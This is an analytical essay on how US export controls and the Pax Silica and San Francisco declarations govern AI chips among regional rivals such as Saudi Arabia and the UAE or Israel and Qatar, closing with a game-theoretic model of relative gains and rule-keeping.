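# Can an alliance govern AI computing power when its members are regional rivals?

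## AI chips, export controls and allies who are rivals

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips, which companies and governments install by the thousand in data centres. Compute governance means steering AI by controlling or monitoring who holds those chips and how they use them. It appeals to governments because chips, which have to be manufactured, sold and shipped, are easier to control than datasets and finished models, which anyone with a copy can duplicate.

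The United States withholds its best chips from opponents, chiefly China, and supplies friendly states with conditions attached. Some of those friendly states are hostile to one another. Israel bombed Qatar's capital in September 2025, and both countries have since joined Pax Silica, the AI supply-chain partnership that Washington launched that December. The usual account of chip controls, which sets the suppliers against China, omits such conflicts.

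### Why anyone can control chips

The supply of AI chips depends on very few companies. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of the chips that train large models; AMD, Google and Amazon account for most of the rest outside China. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of these chips, printing the finest circuit patterns with machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. The fast memory that sits beside the processor comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. A government with influence over any of these firms can slow the supply to a particular buyer, and all of them are based in the United States or in places that rely on it for protection.

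The hardware is also big enough to count when it is installed in bulk. A cluster of a hundred thousand advanced chips draws well over a hundred megawatts and needs substations and cooling plant, which show up in electricity contracts, planning records and satellite images. Smaller quantities are harder to track, because a server with eight chips fits in the back of a van and satellites can't count what is inside a building. The supplier knows exactly how many chips it sold, but becomes less sure over time where they are.

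Finally, buyers remain dependent on foreign suppliers. No Gulf state has a factory that can make advanced AI chips. Chips become outdated within a few years and the software that runs them needs updates, so buyers who want to keep up have to return to their suppliers. This continuing need gives suppliers most of their leverage. Chinese makers, led by Huawei, offer an alternative, and the better it gets, the less Washington can ask of buyers.

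### What an export licence does

An export control is a rule that forbids companies to ship a listed item to certain destinations or users without a government permit, called an export licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and issues the licences. In October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. A year later it extended the licence requirement to several dozen other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar. The rules also cover many goods that foreign factories make with American technology, so they can bind a manufacturer in Taiwan.

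Suppose a state-backed company in the Gulf wants to buy twenty thousand chips. The seller applies for a licence that names the recipient, the product and the quantity. Officials look at who owns the recipient, who its customers are and what it has done with earlier purchases. If they approve the sale, they usually require the recipient not to resell the chips, to guard the building, to keep certain customers out and to report on use. Once the chips ship, the government can no longer block the sale. Its remaining leverage is the threat of refusing the next order, penalties against the firms involved, and whatever inspection the recipient accepted.

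Conditions on customers matter as much as conditions on shipments, because remote access lets people use chips over a network without possessing them. An engineer in a country barred from receiving a chip can rent time on one that was lawfully exported elsewhere.

An export licence sets terms between the supplier and one recipient, so two neighbouring recipients can each hold one without trusting each other or knowing what the other has promised.

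### What makes two allies rivals

Rival allies are states that share a patron or an agreement but treat each other as possible military opponents, directly or through proxies. A patron, here usually the United States, is a state that supplies and protects several allies.

1. Tie: both states rely on the same patron for arms, protection or technology, or both belong to the same agreement.
2. Force: one has used force against the other or against its proxies, or officials seriously expect that it will.
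3. Planning: their armed forces train, deploy or buy weapons with each other in mind.

Two states must have an alliance tie to count as allies. Of the other two criteria, the use of force between them counts for more than planning for it. Planning is useful mainly when neither has fired on the other, as evidence of what officials expect. Greece and Turkey, both members of NATO, meet all three criteria.

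The definition excludes three relationships that look similar. Commercial competitors want the same customers, and the worst one can do to the other is take them. Open adversaries such as Israel and Iran have no common patron, so a supplier picks one instead of balancing them. Other states, including most Gulf monarchies, keep up ties with both Washington and Beijing. This worries American officials a great deal, but their concern is the recipient's relationship with China, whereas rivalry between two recipients would be a problem even if China did not exist. A single state can be all of these things to different neighbours.

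### Saudi Arabia and the UAE

Saudi Arabia and the UAE are the hardest pair to classify, because they have spent a decade as partners in the same war. In 2015 they led an Arab coalition into Yemen against the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement that had seized the capital, but they then backed different Yemeni groups. Saudi Arabia wanted a united Yemen on its southern border, while the UAE was interested in the ports and supported the Southern Transitional Council (STC), which wants an independent south. By late 2021, according to Morganbesser's *Allies at Odds*, Saudi-funded fighters were in direct combat with UAE-backed fighters.

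In December 2025 the STC swept through Hadramout and Mahra, Yemen's eastern provinces. Hadramout shares a long border with Saudi Arabia. On 30 December Saudi aircraft bombed the port of Mukalla, where two ships from the Emirati port of Fujairah had just unloaded. The two governments have never agreed on what the ships carried. The Saudi-led coalition alleged that the crews had switched off their tracking devices and landed weapons and combat vehicles for the STC, according to an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Saudi Arabia bombs Yemen port city over weapons shipment from UAE* (2025). The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs replied in its *UAE Statement on Ongoing Developments in Yemen* (2025) that the ships carried no weapons, that the vehicles were for Emirati troops, and that Riyadh had known about them and agreed that they would stay in the port. The coalition rejected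 that reply a day later, according to the Saudi Gazette's *Arab Coalition details violations linked to unauthorized weapons shipment at Al-Mukalla port* (2025).

In this argument, two members of one coalition could not agree on what was in a shipment, who would receive it or whether anybody had authorised it. Export licences, including those for chips, are supposed to settle these questions.

The UAE announced within hours of the strike that it would pull its remaining troops out of Yemen. Saudi Arabia and the UAE easily meet the criterion of a tie to Washington. The Insider's *Gulf buddies* notes that Washington announced major non-NATO ally status for Saudi Arabia in November 2025 and had made the UAE a major partner the year before. They also meet the criterion on force. Joshua Krasna, writing for the Moshe Dayan Center at Tel Aviv University, calls the Saudi strikes the first direct military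 confrontation between the two states. The case is weakest on planning, because there is little public sign that either army prepares for war with the other, and The Insider thinks such a war unlikely. The two therefore count as rival allies, but they have fought through proxies apart from one direct strike on an Emirati-linked cargo.

Saudi Arabia and the UAE also compete commercially. Krasna describes a Saudi rule that firms seeking government contracts must put their regional headquarters in the kingdom, which draws offices away from Dubai, and a new Saudi airline meant to compete with the Emirati carriers. Both governments see themselves as future AI powers. Commercial rivalry alone would hardly trouble a chip supplier, but because the two countries are also at odds over Yemen, an Emirati data centre may worry a Saudi official for reasons beyond lost business.

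### Israel and Qatar

On 9 September 2025 Israel attacked Hamas leaders in Doha, where Qatar was hosting the group's negotiators. The strike killed five Hamas members and a Qatari security officer, according to JURIST's *Trump announces formal US commitment to Qatar*. Qatar had been a major non-NATO ally of the United States since 2022 and hosts the largest American base in the Middle East, but neither the alliance nor the base protected it. The Washington Examiner's *Netanyahu expressed ‘regret’ to Qatari prime minister over strike* reports that President Trump said he tried unsuccessfully to have the strike called off when the US military told him it was coming.

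On 29 September, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, expressed regret to his Qatari counterpart on a call that Trump hosted, and the three agreed on a mechanism for handling grievances. The same day Trump signed an executive order, published by the White House as *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar*, under which the United States treats any armed attack on Qatar as a threat to its own peace and security. The order also directs American officials to continue joint contingency planning with Qatar against foreign aggression, but it names no aggressor. Iran is the obvious candidate, though Israel had bombed Doha twenty days earlier.

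Israel and Qatar meet the tests for ties to the United States and for the use of force between them. Both are American partners, Israel has bombed Qatar's capital, and Qatar now has a written American guarantee that covers attacks by Israel. Israel's target was Hamas, and Qatar has no evident plan to attack Israel, which affects how likely a repeat is but not whether the pair meets the tests. The guarantee may not last. CSIS's *Why Trump’s Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift* calls it unprecedented for an Arab country and points out that the next president can easily reverse it.

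### Two pairs on the edge

Japan and South Korea object to each other's account of history, and both claim a group of islets in the sea between them, which South Korean forces regularly practise defending. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. But neither government expects the other to attack, and both are protected by American defence treaties that they plan around together. The drills alone are not enough for the pair to meet the definition, though the 2019 episode shows that one ally can put pressure on another's chip industry without any thought of war.

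India and Pakistan have the opposite problem: they are clearly military rivals but share no alliance on compute. They exchanged missile and drone strikes as recently as May 2025, and each builds its forces around the other. They share a patron in a loose sense, since Pakistan has been a major non-NATO ally of the United States since 2004 and India buys American arms. But India belongs to Pax Silica and Pakistan does not, so Pakistan views Indian data centres from outside the group and has neither a vote nor a membership it could lose.

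Regional disputes have become harder to contain, though. Within days of the Doha strike, Saudi Arabia signed a mutual defence agreement with nuclear-armed Pakistan. On 7 August 2026, Turkey joined them in the Mecca Joint Defence Agreement, which treats an armed attack on one of the three as an attack on all, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia, Turkiye and Pakistan sign Makkah joint defense agreement* (2026). If a dispute among Gulf states led to an attack on Saudi territory, it would, on paper, involve Turkey and Pakistan.

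### How fixed are the new camps?

In *The Gulf's New NATO?*, an essay for the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, Rachel Bronson sees one loose coalition forming among the UAE, Israel, Greece and India, and another among Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Pakistan, with Egypt and Qatar moving closer to the Saudis. Several developments support her view. Israel stationed Iron Dome air defences in the UAE during the 2026 war with Iran. The UAE left OPEC, the Saudi-led oil cartel, that spring and stayed out of a Saudi maritime alliance in July. In Sudan's civil war, Saudi Arabia has backed the army and the UAE has backed the paramilitary force fighting it.

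Krasna thinks the blocs are less united than people suggest. Egypt and Turkey, both supposedly in the Saudi camp, depend far more on Emirati money than on Saudi money. Marcus Schneider of the Friedrich Ebert Foundation also says in DW's *Who will 'win' as new alliances emerge in Middle East?* (2026) that these are not rigid alliances.

Events since August favour the sceptics. The Houthis resumed attacks on Saudi Arabia in the summer, and on 29 September the Emirati vice president flew to the kingdom, the first senior visit since the rift, according to The Straits Times' *UAE vice president visits Saudi Arabia in first visit since rift* (2026). In mid-October, *The Guardian* reported that the UAE would again pay southern Yemeni forces to fight the Houthis, with Saudi air cover, according to Dunya News' *UAE agrees with Saudi Arabia to re-enter Yemen conflict*. Kristian Coates Ulrichsen, in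 the Arab Gulf States Institute's *A Saudi-UAE Thaw?*, sees the change as pragmatic coordination "at least for the time being".

The Mukalla strike and that reported deal were less than ten months apart. Saudi Arabia and the UAE had already been through a similar reversal with Qatar, which they boycotted together from 2017 to 2021 and which Riyadh now courts. A supplier therefore cannot decide just once which of its customers are friends or enemies of each other, because the chips it ships this year will still be running after the next reversal.

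### Three risks, kept apart

People who worry about spreading compute among such states tend to run three dangers together.

Diversion happens when controlled chips, or the use of them, reach a user whom the supplier has forbidden. In August 2025, US prosecutors charged two people in California with sending Nvidia chips to China through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. If the charge is true, this was diversion, but it did not give a new country an advanced capability, since Chinese laboratories already trained strong models, and it did not start a conflict.

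Proliferation is the spread of an advanced capability to more states or groups, lawfully or unlawfully. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trained a language model called Falcon on chips rented from Amazon, and in 2023 it published the model for anyone to download. Nobody broke a rule, but the United Arab Emirates gained its first strong model, and anyone with the necessary hardware could run it too.

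Escalation means that a dispute becomes more violent or draws in more states. The Doha strike was escalation alone, because no forbidden user gained anything from it and no technology spread. Mukalla is less clear-cut, because the Saudi complaint was about weapons reaching the wrong people.

The remedies also differ. Strict checks on a data centre's customers can stop diversion, but they won't stop a licensed owner from lawfully building up a capability. Withholding chips may slow that owner down or lead it to buy from Huawei instead. Neither measure would have prevented Israel's air strike on Doha.

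Rivalry between allies need not make each of these risks worse than it would be if the same chips went to states on good terms. A rival may leak chips to spite a neighbour, but it may also watch that neighbour's ports more closely than any American inspector would, as the Saudis evidently watched Mukalla. Rivalry could also break an arrangement for governing compute without raising any of the three risks, if one member refuses to meet or share an inspection report with a state that bombed it. Yet a pact might still work tolerably well even if all three risks rose.

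## The arrangements now in force

As of December 2026, what people call alliance-based control of AI chips consists of two largely separate arrangements. American officials decide who may receive chips, country by country and often company by company, and prosecutors can pursue companies that ignore those decisions. More than two dozen governments have also signed the Pax Silica Declaration, which promises cooperation on AI supply chains but cannot be enforced. No treaty, quota or shared rulebook governs AI chips among US allies.

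Washington did once write a single rule for the whole world. It dropped the rule two days before companies had to comply.

### One rule for every country

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Exporters would need a licence to ship advanced AI chips anywhere, and the Commerce Department sorted countries into three tiers that determined how strictly the requirement would apply. The United States and eighteen close allies, among them Japan, South Korea, Britain and Taiwan, faced few limits. Exporters could expect to be refused licences for China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes. All other countries fell into the middle tier, including Israel, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Greece, Turkey, India and Pakistan.

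The US Commerce Department capped each middle-tier country's chips at a total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million over 2025 to 2027. TPP combines how fast a chip calculates with the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the cap came to roughly 50,000 H100s. A government could double its cap by signing a security agreement with Washington.

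Companies could exceed the country cap by qualifying as validated end users, which meant meeting security standards and reporting regularly. An American cloud company with that status could put up to 7% of its worldwide AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. Firms based in the middle tier could also qualify, with a ceiling that rose to about 320,000 H100s per country by the end of 2027. The Commerce Department would have set the tiers, read the reports and withdrawn the status from anyone who broke the terms, without giving other governments a say.

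The tiers put both members of every pair discussed so far in the same tier: Israel with Qatar, Saudi Arabia with the UAE, Greece with Turkey, India with Pakistan and, in the top tier, Japan with South Korea. This was probably an accident of sorting countries by their closeness to Washington, and it did not make the rule popular. Poland and Switzerland complained loudly about being in the middle tier. Still, Saudi officials who resented their cap could see that the UAE had the same one.

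On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, arguing in part that it insulted dozens of friendly countries by ranking them second. The regulations still contain a worldwide licence requirement for the most powerful chips, however. Under guidance from May 2025 and May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces this requirement only for certain groups of countries, and for companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an arms embargo. BIS described these arrangements in July 2026 in the Federal Register notice for a later rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*.

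Fourteen months after the announcement, Commerce was still relying on guidance instead of a replacement rule. A buyer in a friendly country therefore has less security than it may think, because Commerce could probably start enforcing the worldwide requirement again just by issuing new guidance.

### From the Gulf visits to the November licences

President Trump landed in Riyadh on the day Commerce announced the rescission, and went on to Doha and Abu Dhabi. Saudi Arabia had just launched Humain, a state-owned AI company, and Nvidia promised it a first delivery of 18,000 of its newest chips. In Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments unveiled plans for an AI campus that would eventually draw five gigawatts. G42, an Emirati technology group chaired by the country's national security adviser, would build it. According to press reports, up to 500,000 chips a year were under discussion.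 Qatar's agreements that week were mostly about aircraft and defence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) also refers to the UAE's commitment, in the May 2025 framework, to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. Chips for the Gulf still needed licences, so Washington could hold back shipments until the investments were firm, and according to press reports in autumn 2025, it did.

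The large approvals came on 19 November 2025, the day after the Saudi crown prince visited the White House. The US Commerce Department authorised Humain and G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, on condition that both met what it called rigorous security and reporting requirements. A Blackwell chip has more than twice the total processing performance (TPP) of an H100, so each approval exceeded the basic three-year cap that the Diffusion Rule would have set for the company's entire country.

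The two numbers were identical, almost certainly not by coincidence. Whatever Washington's reasons, equal quantities meant that neither government faced the embarrassment of explaining why its neighbour had received more. Less than six weeks later, Saudi aircraft bombed Emirati-linked cargo at Mukalla.

Legally, these were ordinary licences. Commerce decided on them after the usual consultation with other departments, and BIS is responsible for checking that the recipients keep to the terms. American law treats licensing information as confidential, so the public knows little beyond the ceiling and the general nature of the conditions. If a company breaks the terms, Commerce can refuse later shipments or bar it from American goods altogether. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a person who wilfully violates the rules faces up to twenty years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.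 These penalties apply only to people and firms. A government that ignores violations by one of its companies breaks no American law, and Washington's remedy is to stop supplying that government.

### What the July 2026 rule gives the UAE

Riyadh and Abu Dhabi were on equal terms for less than eight months. On 10 July 2026 BIS changed the export regulations themselves to give the UAE, and no other country, a new status.

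The regulations sort countries into groups. Group D contains countries that raise particular concerns: D:1 for national security, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missile technology, and D:5 for arms embargoes. Group A contains partners, and the close partners in A:5 may receive many sensitive goods under a standing exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA). The rule moved the UAE from D:3 and D:4 to A:5.

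The UAE's change of country groups would by itself have ended its licence requirement for AI chips. BIS applies the requirement to countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5 unless they are also in A:5 or A:6, and the UAE had just moved from the first set to the second. But BIS kept the requirement for the UAE by name and then exempted a list of recipients. People who describe the result as unrestricted access overlook the retained requirement.

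The exemption covers three kinds of recipient:

- Emirati government agencies, including the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces. State-owned corporations, contractors and grantees do not count, so the national oil company would still need a licence.
- G42, including its cloud subsidiary, and a sister company called Core42. They may receive chips but do not get the STA exception for other goods.
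- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. They get both.

If G42 orders servers for a hall in Abu Dhabi, the exporter needs no licence, provided that G42 is the final recipient and every end user is also on the list. If a private hosting company in Dubai places the same order, the exporter has to apply for a licence. If G42 takes delivery and later passes the servers to that company, the transfer needs a licence too, because the requirement covers movements within the UAE as well as shipments to it. The purchaser and any intermediary do not have to be on the list.

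Remote access is harder to govern because Commerce has traditionally not treated the sale of computing time as an export, and the list of approved entities sets no conditions on their tenants. BIS did expressly keep part 744 of the regulations in force for approved recipients. That part requires licences for certain end uses and end users in any country, such as work on weapons of mass destruction or deals with blacklisted firms. BIS warned cloud providers in its May 2025 guidance that they may need a licence if they know that a customer based in an embargoed country will train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A provider that does not know, or deliberately avoids asking, is much harder to catch. Any promises G42 made to Washington earlier about its customers may still bind it, but the July rule contains none.

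It also sets no limit on how many chips an approved recipient may import before its approval ends, whereas the November approvals allowed each company at most 35,000.

BIS gave the Emirati firms G42 and Core42 until 6 April 2027 to become American companies, but did not define what this involves. If they do not convert, they must apply to keep their status. A note attached to the list is stricter than the accompanying explanation, because under the note both firms' approvals expire on that date unless BIS issues a notice to the contrary. Even if the firms convert, they would therefore keep their approvals only if BIS acts in time. As of early December 2026, the two firms, which are behind the largest AI project in the region, have four months to convert or ask for an extension.

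A company can seek to join the list by asking for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce has thirty days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, have no stated role. Officials are supposed to weigh the applicant's record and its ability to comply. BIS has also said it intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that is not on the list.

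Inspection is limited by comparison. BIS keeps an Export Control Officer in the UAE and relies on cooperation with the Emirati authorities, whose system of trade controls it praises. Exporters must keep records and file shipping data, but the rule does not set up a programme of visits to the approved data centres. BIS also expects about fifty fewer licence applications a year across all goods, which would give American officials fewer reasons to ask who is buying and why.

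Breaking the rules carries the penalties already described, and BIS could also remove a company from the list. BIS promoted the country through a rule that took effect the day it was adopted, without prior notice or public comment. It could demote the whole country just as quickly, but chips already there would stay.

The change of group also removed restrictions on American support for Emirati drone programmes and opened the way to licence-free exports of some military items. These changes are likely to interest a neighbour more than the chips. BIS justified the upgrade partly by the UAE's help in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign in the 2026 war with Iran. The rule is as much a reward for a military partner as an AI policy. No step in the rule involved asking any other ally.

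### Where the neighbours stand

Saudi Arabia and Qatar were both in group D:4 in the 2025 tables, and in neither A:5 nor A:6. Unless Commerce has moved them since, American exporters still need a licence to send advanced chips to either country, and Humain's access depends on how many Commerce approves. Israel was also in D:4, but it was in A:6 too, which lifts the licence requirement under BIS's formula.

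Lining up the old pairs against these groups, and against the two declarations that the next pages describe, gives an untidy picture.

| State | Licence for the most powerful chips | Signed Pax Silica | Signed San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Needed, except for listed recipients | Yes | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | Needed | No | No |
| Israel | Not needed | Yes | Yes |
| Qatar | Needed | Yes | Yes |
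| Greece | Not needed | Yes | No |
| Turkey | Not needed | No | No |
| India | Not needed | Yes | Yes |
| Pakistan | Needed | No | No |

Controls on end uses and on Chinese-owned buyers apply everywhere, even in countries that don't need licences. Signing a declaration evidently does not make chips easier to get. Qatar signed both declarations and needs licences, while Turkey signed neither and does not need them because it is in Country Group A:5. A state that wants chips has to persuade the Commerce Department, whereas the State Department runs Pax Silica.

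### Pax Silica

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025: the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Qatar became the eighth on 12 January 2026, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Israeli aircraft had bombed Qatar's capital four months earlier. The UAE joined within days, India in February, and Sweden, Finland, the Philippines and Norway in the spring. Ten more countries signed in late June: Germany, Greece, Portugal, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama, Paraguay and Kazakhstan. Italy signed at the end of July.

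ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington technology policy think tank, counts 25 signatories by August. Longer lists reach 27 by adding the European Union and the Netherlands, a partner that has not signed. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records that the Commission signed for the EU as a whole, so Germany, Greece and some other member states take part both individually and through the EU. Canada is an observer, and Estonia is usually counted as one, although it reportedly signed in June. Taiwan is also an observer, even though it makes nearly all of the advanced chips that the partnership exists to protect.

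Membership closely follows the division between the two loose coalitions that Rachel Bronson described. The UAE, Israel, Greece and India have joined, while Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Pakistan and Egypt have not. Qatar is the only member from the Saudi side. In three of the four pairs in the table, one rival is a member and the other is not. Israel and Qatar are the only pair in which both are members.

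Saudi Arabia's absence from the declaration does not show that Washington favoured one regional rival over another. The declaration has no procedure for joining, so an absent state may not have been invited, may have declined, or may still be bargaining. Washington seems to issue the invitations, since its special envoy Sergio Gor invited Bangladesh in August. Saudi Arabia also has its own AI agreements with the United States and its own chip licences. Even so, officials in Riyadh can notice which states are included without believing that Washington left theirs out on purpose.

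The *Pax Silica Declaration* that the members signed is about a page and a half long, and nearly all its verbs are ones such as "affirm", "recognize", "believe" and "encourage". It lists compute among the parts of the supply chain on which the signatories would like to cooperate, and data centres among the networks they hope to build. The signatories will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to AI technology, but the text does not specify who counts as trusted or who decides. The passage closest to chip control concerns cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies" against undue access to sensitive technology, so each member enforces its own rules, if it has any. Australian Mining's *Australia signs key declaration bolstering importance of critical minerals* calls the declaration non-binding, and nothing in the wording suggests otherwise.

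The group has no decision-making body. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, convenes the meetings and announces the initiatives. There are no inspections, and no commitment is precise enough to breach. The declaration does not bar members from joining rival groups, and Singapore and Kazakhstan also belong to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China promoted.

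Projects under the Pax Silica name raise sharper questions of authority. In May 2026 the head of the Philippine agency developing an industrial zone at New Clark City said that Washington had asked for the zone to operate under American law and for its personnel to have diplomatic immunity. The Philippine government refused. Helberg denied seeking immunity and said the aim was legal certainty for investors. Whichever account is right, the dispute shows that the declaration had settled little about who governs a site built in its name.

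In June Helberg announced a system to move AI goods faster between partners. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) reports that the system would combine pre-approved processing with cargo verification and risk assessment by AI. It is the closest thing to a working control under the Pax Silica label. It would help an official tell whether a container's contents match its paperwork, which the Saudis and the Emiratis could not agree on at Mukalla. However, neither state has to accept the other's checks, and only one of them is a member of Pax Silica.

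### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 ten members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. According to the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which quotes the State Department at length, the ten are the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the UAE. They were the first ten states to sign the original text, and later members such as Germany and Greece are not among them.

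The State Department said that the document turned shared principles into "a working partnership with a common baseline". The baseline consists of descriptions of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. The first covers goods, software, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities whose theft or illicit transfer could give hostile actors a significant military, intelligence or economic advantage. The second includes ports, energy networks, communications and logistics systems, and the digital platforms that run them. Advanced chips clearly fit the first description, and a large data centre would easily fit the second.

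The signatories' agreement on what needs protection is useful because export officials in ten countries could in principle start working from the same list. They did not agree on whom they are protecting it from. The State Department's account does not define "hostile actors", and Israel and Qatar would not name the same ones. The ten governments also affirmed that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all", but nothing in the account covers an attack by one participant on another's ports or data centres.

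The declaration proposes five working groups:

1. policy frameworks that favour innovation;
2. adoption of advanced AI, which the State Department now calls super intelligence, across the economy;
3. cooperation along the whole supply chain;
4. safe harbours and supply-chain security hubs;
5. security and resilience.

None of the groups has export licensing or data-centre inspection in its title, though the last two could take them up. The signatories also call for stronger enforcement, but this too concerns national policies. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the text imposes no immediate trade restrictions. Until the groups exist and make decisions, a signatory that ignores the declaration loses only goodwill in Washington.

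Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) describes Israel, the UAE and Qatar as deepening regional cooperation with Washington. That description fits, because each country's chip supply depends far more on its relationship with the United States than on anything it has agreed with the other two. The five groups would be this arrangement's first standing forum for their officials to discuss AI security together.

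Funding may give the partnership more substance than its texts do. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million cargo-verification project in Panama, and raises the question of how the partners will finance and monitor them. If the Panama project works, it will show whether shipments through a canal port match their papers, but it will not cover tenants who log in from abroad to a server lawfully installed in Abu Dhabi.

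## Why rivalry makes members harder to hold together

Members of Pax Silica can hardly break their promises, because they have made so few. Under a stricter arrangement, in which governments jointly decided who could use advanced chips, each member would have much more to do. A short argument suggests that rival allies would not do it:

1. Controls on compute work only if members share information, enforce the rules evenly and accept punishment when they break them.
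2. Rival allies resist all three.
3. Therefore controls weaken when members are rivals.

Both premises need qualifying, because rivals are fairly good at sharing one kind of information, and how much members have to do depends on who runs the controls.

### What members would have to do

To catch a leak, someone has to know how many chips each data centre holds, who rents them and which shipments never arrived. Governments dislike giving a rival these details, partly because a list of sites would help it choose targets in a war. Qatari officials who had to disclose the location and power supply of every large server hall would remember that Israel bombed Doha in 2025. Admitting mistakes is also riskier among rivals. If a Saudi company lost track of five hundred chips and Riyadh admitted it, Emirati diplomats could use the admission in Washington to argue for a smaller Saudi allocation.

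On the other hand, rivals watch one another closely and readily report what they find, as the Saudis did at Mukalla. Lieshout (1992) argues in *Neo-institutional realism* that states cooperate more easily in groups small enough for members to notice when one fails to do its part.

Rivalry gives inspectors some of the information they need, because members report their neighbours' leaks, but they keep quiet about their own. They also gain from exaggerating, so officials in Washington have to discount even their true reports. Saudi Arabia and the UAE, for example, have never agreed on what was landed at the Yemeni port of Mukalla. Inspectors can use rivals' tips, but somebody else has to check them.

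Rivalry makes enforcement harder too. A government that polices its data centres strictly loses customers and time. It may accept the loss if it believes its neighbours are equally strict, but rivals have the least reason to believe this of each other. The UAE would also have to police G42, whose chairman is the country's national security adviser.

However, members may not need to enforce the rules themselves. American officials write the export licences and American prosecutors charge smugglers, so Riyadh does not have to trust an Emirati regulator. This works well for shipments but less well for policing what tenants do inside a building in Abu Dhabi, where American officials depend on local cooperation. The arrangement also depends on Washington being even-handed, and in July 2026 Washington promoted only the UAE.

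Rivalry seems to do the most damage when an alliance punishes a member. A state that loses its chip supply while its rival keeps buying falls behind the neighbour it fears most. It will be tempted to reject the verdict, blame the rival and leave the alliance. But the same fear should make the state more careful to follow the rules in the first place, because a government that could accept losing a shipment may find it intolerable if the shipment goes to its rival. Both effects depend on how much a state minds its rival getting ahead, which political scientists have tried to express as a formula.

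### Relative gains

A relative gain is what a state gains compared with a rival, not its total gain. In the 1980s, liberal institutionalists such as Robert Keohane argued that states care mostly about their own total gains and that institutions help them cooperate. The essay *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) quotes a later list by Keohane and Lisa Martin of what institutions can do, including providing information and making commitments more credible.

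Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) replied for the realists, who stress conflict. No authority stands above states to enforce their promises, so a partner that grows stronger today may be a threat later. In a passage that Lieshout quotes, Grieco predicts that a state that expects its partners to gain more will stay out of an arrangement, quit it or commit very little to it, even when its own gain is large.

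Grieco put the idea into a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

U is how much the state values the outcome overall, V is its own gain, W is its rival's gain, and k is the weight it puts on the gap between the two gains. When k is zero, the state cares only about its own gain. Grieco held that k is always above zero, even between allies.

The formula allows more cooperation than the surrounding text implies. In Lieshout's example, a state expects to gain 25 from a deal and its partner expects to gain 60. With k at 0.7, U is 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, so the state joins. With k at 0.8, U falls to −3 and the state would refuse.

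Lieshout also points out that a state should compare a deal with what happens if it refuses. Suppose Saudi Arabia is the state with 25 and the UAE the one with 60. With k at 1, accepting is worth −10 to Riyadh. If its refusal would end the deal for both countries, refusing is worth 0, so Riyadh does better to refuse. If Washington would sell to the UAE regardless, refusing is worth −60, because Riyadh would get nothing and its rival would be 60 ahead. A state preoccupied with its rival therefore has good reason to wreck a joint agreement, and equally good reason to take whatever a patron offers it separately.

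### A worked example

The same formula shows how rivalry affects a lasting agreement. In an illustrative example, two members decide each year whether to follow the chip rules or cheat. If both follow them, each gets a payoff of 3. If both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Nobody has measured any government's actual payoffs.

The members face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but if both cheat, both end up worse off than if they had kept the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* stresses this feature. Repeated dealings offer a way out, because each member can deter cheating by keeping the rules until the other cheats and then cheating for good.

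Whether that threat works depends on how patient the members are. The discount factor, d, is the weight a state puts on next year's payoff relative to this year's, so d = 0.5 means that next year counts half as much. A member that keeps the rules gets 3 every year. A member that cheats gets 5 that year and 1 in every later year, a discounted average of 5(1 − d) + d. Keeping the rules is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − d) + d, which means d must be at least 0.50.

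When k is 1, equal outcomes keep their value because there is no gap. A member that cheats alone gains 5 and is also 5 ahead, so the outcome is worth 10 to it. The condition becomes 3 ≥ 10(1 − d) + d, and the patience needed rises to 0.78.

A patron can lower the patience needed again. Suppose the United States fines a member that cheats 3 in every later year, and the member treats the fine as a plain loss, separate from its comparison with its rival. Each later year is then worth −2 to that member instead of 1, and the patience needed falls to 0.58.

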